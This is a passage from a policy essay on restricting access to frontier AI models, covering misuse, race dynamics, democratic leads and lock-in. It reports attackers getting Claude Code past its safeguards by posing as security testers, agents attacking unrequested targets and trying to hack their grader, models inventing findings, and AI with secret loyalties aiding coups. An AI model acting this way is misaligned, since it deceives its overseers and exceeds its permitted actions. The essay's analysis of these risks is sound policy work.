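In reality, some holders are more likely to misuse a model than others. Suppose that 90 of the hundred are careful, with a 0.1 per cent chance of misuse each, and ten are reckless, with a 5 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one misuse is then about 45 per cent. Excluding all 90 careful holders reduces it only to 40 per cent, while excluding the ten reckless ones reduces it to about 9 per cent. A gate's value therefore depends heavily on how well it separates the two groups. Nationality is a crude test, because the June order in principle left Fable available to a reckless American but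 not to a careful Canadian.

Gating may also have to be very strict to reduce misuse much. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, would reduce the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows beforehand whether a new technology will let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and over most of that range half as many attackers would still be enough to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people with access would achieve little. Project Glasswing restricted access far more than that, to about 200 vetted organisations.

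### Terrorists and rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a national security policy on similar reasoning. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data to AI developers, at the time, so two of the three had commercial ties to the industry.

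Hendrycks and colleagues would decide whether to spread a technology by asking whether it favours attack or defence. They would spread defensive technologies widely, but not those that favour attack and could cause catastrophic harm. Technologies that favour attack but do only local harm are, in their view, open to debate. They think AI often favours attack in biology and against critical infrastructure. A pathogen multiplies while scientists are still looking for a cure. Operators of power grids and water plants may leave known flaws unrepaired for years, because they cannot interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

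The authors propose three kinds of control:

- Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences for sales, notice of every resale and inspections to check that the chips are where the owner says.
- Developers would protect weights and research ideas against theft, including by their own staff. Governments would agree never to allow the open release of a model as capable as an expert virologist.
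- Developers would build safeguards into their models and check who their customers are. A virologist could get access to sensitive abilities after verification, and lose it after trying to get round the safeguards.

These controls are meant to stop terrorists and small pariah states, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect them to stop China. Securing a laboratory against a superpower's spies could take years, and it would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They hope China will guard its own chips out of self-interest, just as self-interest led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate against the spread of nuclear material. They would also rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than license them, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep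 up. Their argument strongly supports vetting customers in every country, but it gives much less support to a licence requirement that applies to customers just because they are foreign.

### Evidence of misuse

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one phase, the model worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes.

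The operators got the model to cooperate by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

This case supports restricting access to model weights more clearly than it supports restricting access by nationality. Anthropic could ban the accounts and warn the victims only because it hosted the model. Its ban on use from within China had not kept the group out.

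The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its use by every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic also examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separated low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. If that is right, more of the people who want to do harm are now able to do it.

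Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos. This fits the view that restrictions work, but Fable was on public sale for much of that summer, so its safeguards may explain the result better than limits on access. Attackers used older and weaker models, which the June order did not cover. Some used access keys stolen from legitimate customers, in one case for about three weeks, and checking customers at sign-up would not have stopped them. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it has a commercial interest in finding little misuse of its newest products.

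Government tests also show that AI models are becoming more capable of cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise results that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026 from a realistic simulated attack on a company's network. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of the attack and took nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, at a cost of about £65 per attempt. No public model completed the whole attack. The models struggled with reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its finished form) and with managing several processes at once. Their activity was also fairly easy to detect.

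Some of these limits did not last long. In July, British and American government testers switched off the safeguards of the strongest closed models and had them attack a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The models completed all 32 steps in six or seven of every ten attempts, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in one of every ten. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* quotes an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

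Woodward and Rogoyski point out that real attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. None has come near the scale of devastation in Bostrom's definition. There is evidence that attacks have become cheaper and require less skill, so more people can carry them out, but the claim that AI will enable a catastrophe remains a forecast.

### A model of the race

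Misuse is one danger, and haste among developers is another. Bostrom describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or let a more reckless competitor overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this situation into a small mathematical model with the following rules:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ with equal probability.
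- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *e* = 0, teams do not mind who wins. With *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

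A large µ means that capability decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning itself is worth *s* to the team, because its AI works with that probability, while a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the expected gain from cutting the corner is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra chance of causing a disaster, which matters only if the team wins, so it is ε/*n*. At equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

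*se*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) when µ is smaller than *en*, and zero otherwise. Adding teams raises it because a team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins. The gain from cutting corners stays the same. With µ = 1, the risks are:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
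| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

If every team knows every other team's capability, adding teams always raises the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk when µ is low but lowers it when µ is high. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent when µ = 1, but lowers it from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent when µ = 6. The risk can fall because only weak teams take risks when each knows just its own capability, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

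The percentages depend on values of µ and *e* that nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that there is one decisive winner, that every team is equally hostile to every other, that complete safety is possible and that every precaution slows a team down. It leaves out customers, regulators and anything teams might learn from early accidents.

The model also needs care when applied to gating, because its teams are developers, while most people denied access by a gate are users. Keeping chips or weights from would-be developers can reduce *n*. Restricting hosted access reduces *n* only if outsiders would have used the hosted AI model to build competitors, for instance through distillation. It could increase *n* if excluded states responded by funding their own developers, as some foreign politicians proposed in June 2026.

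### What a lead can buy

The version in which every team's capability is public shows why a lead might help. Let Δ be the capability gap between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level slightly below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains by overtaking only if Δ is smaller than *es*, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, that level is 0.3. If the gap doubles or the enmity halves, it rises to 0.6.

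A developer with a lead could use the extra time for precautions such as human review of research done by AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this review as a final backstop that holds machine speed down to human speed. They calculate that automated research running only ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into one year. A developer with a competitor weeks behind would find it hard to stop and check. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI system. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the chance of igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic bomb at three in a million.

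Delay could help defenders too. Bostrom argues that even if every dangerous technology arrives eventually, it is better for protective technologies to arrive first. Project Glasswing applied this idea to software flaws. Nobody can recall model weights once they spread, so restricting them now would also keep open the option of the worldwide halt that Barnett and colleagues want.

But a leader does not have to use its lead to work on safety. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a US national project would require, recommends weighing progress in AI control when deciding which capabilities to develop, but also insists on "an imperative for speed" because of Chinese investment. A government that thinks this way could use any lead to get further ahead. The argument from lead time therefore requires a commitment that makes the leader slow down, which gating alone does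 not provide.

### A rival may speed up

Restrictions can also make the excluded side more hostile. In the race model's simplest version, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product. If a gate cut four teams to two but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would not change.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a state openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would do more than speed up their own programmes. China might sabotage an American project or attack its data centres, because it would see either American success or an American loss of control as a threat to its survival. They therefore reject a US "Manhattan Project" for AI and call their own plan the "Multipolar Strategy". Refusing foreigners access to a commercial model is much less provocative, but a rival could reasonably take repeated refusals as preparation for a monopoly,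 especially if officials described them that way.

A rival denied access can also continue its own research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the technical innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more computing power, so chip controls still slow a rival.

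### Defenders need the models too

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign, and it argues that the abilities that made the campaign possible are also crucial for defence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in selling those abilities, but British officials, who do not, agree. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats better. The NCSC's Paul Chichester said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* that attackers "aren't omnipotent". According to Futurescot, the NCSC has also warned that frontier AI could give attackers the advantage, and it wants AI agents to find and repair weaknesses at machine speed.

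Supporters of restriction can answer that equal access helps attackers more than defenders. A defender who finds a flaw in a water plant's software still has to repair it without shutting off the water, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Restrictions can also allow trusted defenders early access, as Project Glasswing did. This argument supports restricting access by purpose but not by nationality, because a nationality rule shuts out defenders in allied countries while hostile groups go on using other models.

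### Competition can reward safety

In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the race model, one reader objected that AI systems have to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. The model, by Armstrong and colleagues, accounts for part of this, because a team that causes a disaster gains nothing from winning. But it also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Where customers prefer a reliable product, some precautions pay for themselves, and an additional competitor gives buyers another alternative to a careless developer.

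This works for faults that customers notice and that harm them directly, such as a programming assistant that deletes files. It works less well when the victims are strangers, as in a cyberattack or an epidemic, because the customer may be the attacker. The liability rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would make developers pay for some of that harm. It could also make competition safer without reducing the number of competitors, though courts could not collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system.

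## The case that a lead held by one accountable country prevents a worse lock-in

Some defenders of gating argue that it protects against lock-in. In their view, advanced AI may give decisive power to whoever develops it first. An authoritarian government would use that power to make its rule permanent, and a misaligned AI system might do the same. A state with elections, courts and a constitution is more likely to share power later, so keeping it ahead may be the best way to prevent lock-in. Its lead would also concentrate power, but defenders expect this to be temporary, or at least less harmful than the alternatives.

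### Amodei's coalition and official US policy

The best-known version of this argument is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of AI hardware, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

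Amodei writes that even a temporary advantage would serve this purpose, but hopes that democracies could make it durable. The optimistic outcome is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei has a commercial stake in the policy, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and chip controls hold them back. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei later proposed rules for the industry's pace.

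US officials also want a lead, but for different reasons. In January 2025, Trump signed an executive order making it national policy to sustain American "dominance" in AI for the sake of prosperity and security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned of grave danger if China took the lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei endorses that view. The Star (2026) reports that in early October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. A policy of dominance allows for sharing power later but does not commit the US to doing so.

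### Whether AI could give one actor decisive power

Forethought's note on world government describes how the first developer of AGI could decide what happens next for everyone. The note's scenario is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems so quickly that the first project soon has superintelligence while its competitors do not. The project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could still give power back, for example by publishing the weights or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

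How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought says nobody knows any of these, and that competitors might soon catch up. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government can monitor it and seize control. A government's project faces weaker checks, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they received the model's weights.

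In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei likewise fears a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help build the next. He thinks nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror, since powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. Better defences might help, but he thinks only a state with comparable AI could build them. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

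Bauschard objects that this treats national power as a ranking of AI models. A country can have the best model and still lag in robotics, energy or manufacturing, and the next release may end its lead. Drones, for example, require minerals, factories and trained military units. A lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. This objection works well against claims about the value of a small lead today, but less well against Forethought's scenario, in which AI also runs the factories. Even then, building those factories would take time, which rivals could use to respond. Policy therefore has to consider that the first developer might gain decisive power, but no one has shown that it would.

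### Whether an authoritarian state would entrench itself

Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Amodei expects AI to free autocrats from depending on people who might refuse orders. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat because China has advanced AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that has already used AI against the Uyghurs. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including by implication his own, fourth.

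China's record shows that its government is willing to use AI for repression. It is weaker evidence on whether that repression could last for centuries, which depends on the technical arguments that Finnveden and colleagues make about copying, drift and loyalty. Those arguments apply to any government with the right technology, so they do not by themselves show that an authoritarian state would be worse. That depends on what the government wants and whether anyone can remove it before the technology makes removal impossible.

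Even if this premise is true, a democratic lead might not prevent authoritarian lock-in. Amodei warns that the world could divide into spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where no power can defeat the others and each can repress its own people. A democratic lead would protect other countries from conquest by an authoritarian state, but would not necessarily free that state's citizens. In his 2024 essay, Amodei hopes that democracies could get information and AI services past the censors to help dissidents. But he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and he recalls that US policymakers were wrong to think trade would liberalise China.

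### Whether a lead would prevent a takeover by misaligned AI

A misaligned system built in California could entrench itself just as well as one built in Beijing. A lead reduces this danger only if the leading developers use it to be more cautious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that they do so. Amodei was partly persuaded by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic, so American developers do not have this problem under control.

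Amodei believes that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. But according to Bauschard, Amodei would let developers in democracies slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. With a six-month lead, they could slow down by at most six months unless China slowed down too. If China slowed down by three months, the Americans could slow down by nine without falling behind. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) therefore argues that a country considering a slowdown must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

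In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The controls make coordination harder because they give China less reason to trust the United States. The two aims are still compatible, because both governments would lose if an AI system escaped human control.

Bauschard finds a deeper inconsistency in Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey the states that own them. A defender could answer that these are separate risks and that policy should guard against both. But the more likely developers are to lose control, the less it matters which country builds these systems first, and the weaker the case for hurrying to stay ahead.

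### Whether a constitutional state would share power

A constitution requires a government to share power with its own citizens but not with foreigners, and voters may prefer to keep an advantage over other countries. An argument that relies on elections and courts therefore reassures Americans more than it does Indians or Brazilians.

Forethought points to a survey covering 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, only 31 per cent did. This is some evidence that an established democracy would be a safer holder of power than a country chosen at random. But the survey covered attitudes to government at home, and 31 per cent is still a large minority.

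Democracies can also decay. Amodei concedes that some of their safeguards are already eroding, and that AI could make the rest easier to bypass because it needs so few people to operate it. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and would require more than a handful of people to agree before anyone could use a drone army. In his June 2026 essay, he adds that anyone facing hostile government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The danger of a coup by those who control the AI is part of the case against gating, but it also weakens this premise.

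Critics think Amodei trusts existing democracies too much. Current Affairs calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", given who now commands the US military and how it has been used abroad. Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. Lovely quotes Amodei's reply that he has constantly called for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. That reply describes what Amodei wants, but the case for a lead depends on the institutions that would actually hold it.

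The premises have to be weighed together, because a gate can make one country's dominance more likely as well as making another's less likely. Suppose that without a gate there is a 20 per cent chance that an authoritarian state gains decisive power, a 30 per cent chance that a constitutional state does, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody does. With a gate, the chances become 10, 50 and 40 per cent. Assume that the authoritarian state never shares power. The total risk of lock-in then depends on how often the constitutional state also refuses:

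| Chance that the constitutional state refuses to share | Lock-in without a gate | Lock-in with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 38% | 40% |

These numbers are invented, but they show where people can disagree. If nobody would otherwise have gained decisive power, helping a democracy gain it creates a new risk. Someone who considers authoritarian lock-in twice as bad as the democratic kind would favour this gate at every refusal rate below 100 per cent, but anyone who thinks gating barely slows the authoritarian state would reject the gate even if the democracy were fairly trustworthy.

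### Who the argument would exclude

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition whose members would "freely share" chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and keep them from adversaries. Each country would retain full authority over its own affairs. Less closely aligned countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. His January essay also supports providing AI to the intelligence and defence services of America's democratic allies.

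Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the essay to 11 June 2026, one day before Commerce barred foreigners from Anthropic's own models. Nothing in the essay supports excluding a British bank or a Canadian engineer. It does support letting the government block the release of a dangerous model, but only for four kinds of risk and with protections against political favouritism, and the block would apply to American users too.

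Forethought goes further towards including allies, preferring a project controlled by several governments so that if one became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty, though Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power.

Excluding allies would weaken the democratic-lead argument because it removes governments that could restrain the leader and makes the coalition less attractive to join. An official who refuses to exempt even G7 countries must therefore rely on the argument about misuse. Amodei's coalition also differs from the June order in that it would mainly deny rivals the hardware for building frontier models, whereas the order denied foreigners the use of a finished product.

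### Holding power while humanity deliberates

In another version of the argument, the leader would keep the future open instead of making its own system permanent, so that humanity has time for MacAskill's "long reflection". One holder of decisive power, or a small coalition, would stop others from seizing that power or claiming the resources of space, and would accept the same limits itself. Once people had deliberated widely enough, it would transfer power to whatever institutions they chose.

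Forethought gives a practical reason for waiting. Designing a good world government after AGI is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. An interim arrangement would let them put off the decision until they knew more. Amodei's September essay makes a much more modest version of this argument, that slower development would give society time to deliberate publicly about how to use AI. He wants to slow progress without stopping it, to gain a year or two, which is far less than centuries under one guardian.

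The "eternal 1991" differs from the long reflection because it treats the lasting success of liberal democracy as the desired outcome, whereas a reflection would have to allow people to conclude that they wanted something else. A defender of Amodei could reply that people cannot deliberate freely without free speech and protection for dissenters, so some liberal institutions have to come first. This is a good reason to protect those freedoms during the reflection, but it does not show that the United States, or any particular group of countries, should keep a permanent advantage.

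Even temporary rules can have lasting effects. Forethought recommends fixed votes because a country might otherwise take control by rapidly growing its population, which AGI could make possible through digital citizens or artificial wombs. But fixed votes would gradually stop matching the populations they represent. If the interim period lasted for centuries, the initial balance of power could become the kind of inherited arrangement that the reflection was supposed to let people reconsider.

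### Whether anyone could believe a promise to share power

Before it becomes dominant, a leading country can promise to share power, but others need it to keep that promise afterwards. Suppose the country values keeping power at *K* and sharing it at *S*, and other countries would impose a penalty *P* for breaking the promise. If it considers only these values, it keeps the promise when *S* is at least *K* − *P*. Once the country has decisive power, nobody can punish it, so *P* falls towards zero. The promise then depends entirely on whether the country still wants to share, and the people who made it may no longer be in office.

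One answer is to share control before the lead becomes decisive. Partners could hold copies of the weights or vote on how the project uses its systems. Some already have leverage through hardware, because the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch. But Forethought recognises that a coalition containing the whole semiconductor supply chain would be harder for outsiders to pressure, so its promises would become more credible to members but less credible to everyone else.

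Outside inspection could also help. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could report whether a company was following its safety commitments or secretly speeding up. But they could not make a government hand over power, and a company could send them away unless the law required it to keep them.

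Even if the leader is sincere, a rival that doubts its promise and expects permanent subordination has reason to act before the lead becomes decisive. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed US companies were close to AGI. Forethought fears that excluded countries would steal weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes. It hopes that generous benefits and assurances would prevent this, but those countries may not believe the assurances either. Early benefits are more convincing because the recipient does not have to wait for the leader to keep its word.

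### Leadership or hegemony

People outside the coalition may see its lead as domination. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that, regardless of its ethics, the strategy is against the United States' own national security interests.

Chinese writers have made related criticisms. *Anthropic 万字 AI 治理长文* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), introduces a full translation of Amodei's June essay. It describes him as a responsible executive who calls for restraints on his industry but is in effect promoting an unprecedented transfer of power. It also says Silicon Valley's elites are rewriting the rules of human society. The commentary criticizes companies and executives as a class more than the American state. The Chinese government's Global AI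 Governance Initiative of October 2023 objects to the conduct of states, opposing exclusive groups, drawn on ideological lines, that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

China's government has an interest in this position because American controls hold back its developers. Amodei can also reply that the Chinese people have no voice in their government's actions and would suffer most from its use of AI. But they would have no vote in an American-led coalition either. He wants that coalition to keep increasing the advantage of joining over staying out, which would leave latecomers little room to bargain. Even if the whole world eventually joined, as he hopes, the founding democracies would have set the terms of entry.

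## The case that gating by one country entrenches its own values and institutions

Critics of gating fear that if one country kept the strongest AI for itself, its advantages could grow until nobody else could change its values and institutions or escape their influence. They need not assume that the country has bad values or wants to rule others. The works that support this case are mostly about other subjects, such as a merger of AI companies, economic growth or coups, so their arguments apply only partly to a rule about who may use a model.

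### Fewer independent centres of power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if a single project replaced the Western companies now trying to build AGI. Forethought expects power to concentrate for three reasons. The project would absorb its rivals' resources, and few outsiders would still have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models quickly and cheaply, so the rest of the world would get weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, which could give one project more attention than it could give each of several.

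Careful design could offset some of this. The project might let many companies fine-tune its models and sell access to them, and the law might bar it from lobbying or investing in media companies. But the government could reverse this sharing policy at any time, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Forethought asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it, and said it had seen no plan that was close to robust enough.

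Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", but it is very uncertain. The guess could be wrong if a single project is the only way to protect model weights from theft, or if governments fail to regulate a race among several companies. Forethought also puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and someone who puts it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing. Forethought thinks how well governments run either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

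National gating leaves several companies in business, so American developers would still compete for American customers and could expose one another's failures. The point about access applies much better, if the gate covers every strong model. The June order applied only to Anthropic, so a bank in London could still use OpenAI's best public model. Two weeks later, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

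Gating through a published rule requires little contact between companies and officials, but having officials approve customers one by one requires constant contact. RUSI warns that without a common standard each company negotiates alone, which makes it easier for the government to shape what the company offers. Giving the government early access can also help a company win public contracts, so it has a reason to agree. Having several companies provides less independence if they all depend on the same officials.

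However, gating could create new centres of power abroad. RUSI reports that a British coalition including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission has proposed measures to build up Europe's own AI infrastructure. Other countries also have skilled researchers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. But excluded countries would also need chips and money, and RUSI questions whether the push for sovereignty will make them genuinely independent.

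### An economic lead that compounds

A country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that countries keep their relative size when they all grow exponentially at the same rate. If the US economy is eight times as large as Britain's, it stays that way. AGI could change this by making larger economies grow faster, because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would then produce still more output.

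In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is *kY*, where *Y* is its output and *k* is a constant. Output after *t* years is then

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start. Suppose the leading country begins with 60 units of output and the rest of the world, as one trading bloc, begins with 40. If *k* is 0.0005, the leader at first grows by 3 per cent a year and the rest by 2 per cent.

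| Year | Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By year 33 the leader's output would double in two months. Shortly afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so real growth would have to slow at some point. By then the leader might already produce nearly everything. If both economies had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60 per cent.

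The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, though Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Such gaps can last a long time. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about one twenty-fifth today.

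The leading country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. If it has less, and the other countries trade freely with one another, their combined economy is larger and will pull ahead. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. Forethought thinks AI could take it past half, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

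No country makes everything it needs, and producing advanced chips depends on companies in many countries. Forethought considers a scenario in which the leader stops trading and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have the same share of world output, and it would recover quickly if its economy soon doubled every year or faster. A credible threat to stop trading might be enough to win the leader favourable terms.

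Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can imitate them, as China and Japan did during their years of rapid growth. Customers can copy a rented model through distillation, and engineers can reverse-engineer a robot or a chip. American companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States. A company might earn the most by having its AI instruct workers in a German factory, and the robots made there could then build the next generation in Germany.

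Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Gating could be part of that effort, and Forethought's most likely scenario is that the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. If the United States acted alone, it would have to shut out other democracies and make its own citizens poorer, at least for a while. The current administration, by contrast, wants to achieve dominance by exporting American technology.

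A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying would become much harder once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets well enough to leak them or spy for a rival. The commenter thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. This argument is stronger for leaks than for products, because buyers could still examine what the leader sold. Other countries would also have time to catch up if progress in AI software levelled off while factories still took years to build.

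Allies also have reason for caution, because the leading country could later outgrow them too. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding commitment might prevent this, but the June order gave allies little reassurance.

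Economic dominance would mainly lock in the balance of power between states, and Americans could still change their own laws and morals. Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which it finds unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and more physical capital than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought estimated that capital would at first double only about once a year after AGI, but it now considers faster doubling more plausible than it did then.

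### A small group could take over the gating country

Even if the gating country is a democracy when its lead begins, a few people might later take control of both the country and its AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Soldiers and officials might refuse to join a coup, but leaders could replace them with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person, or with systems that appear to serve the public but have a secret loyalty.

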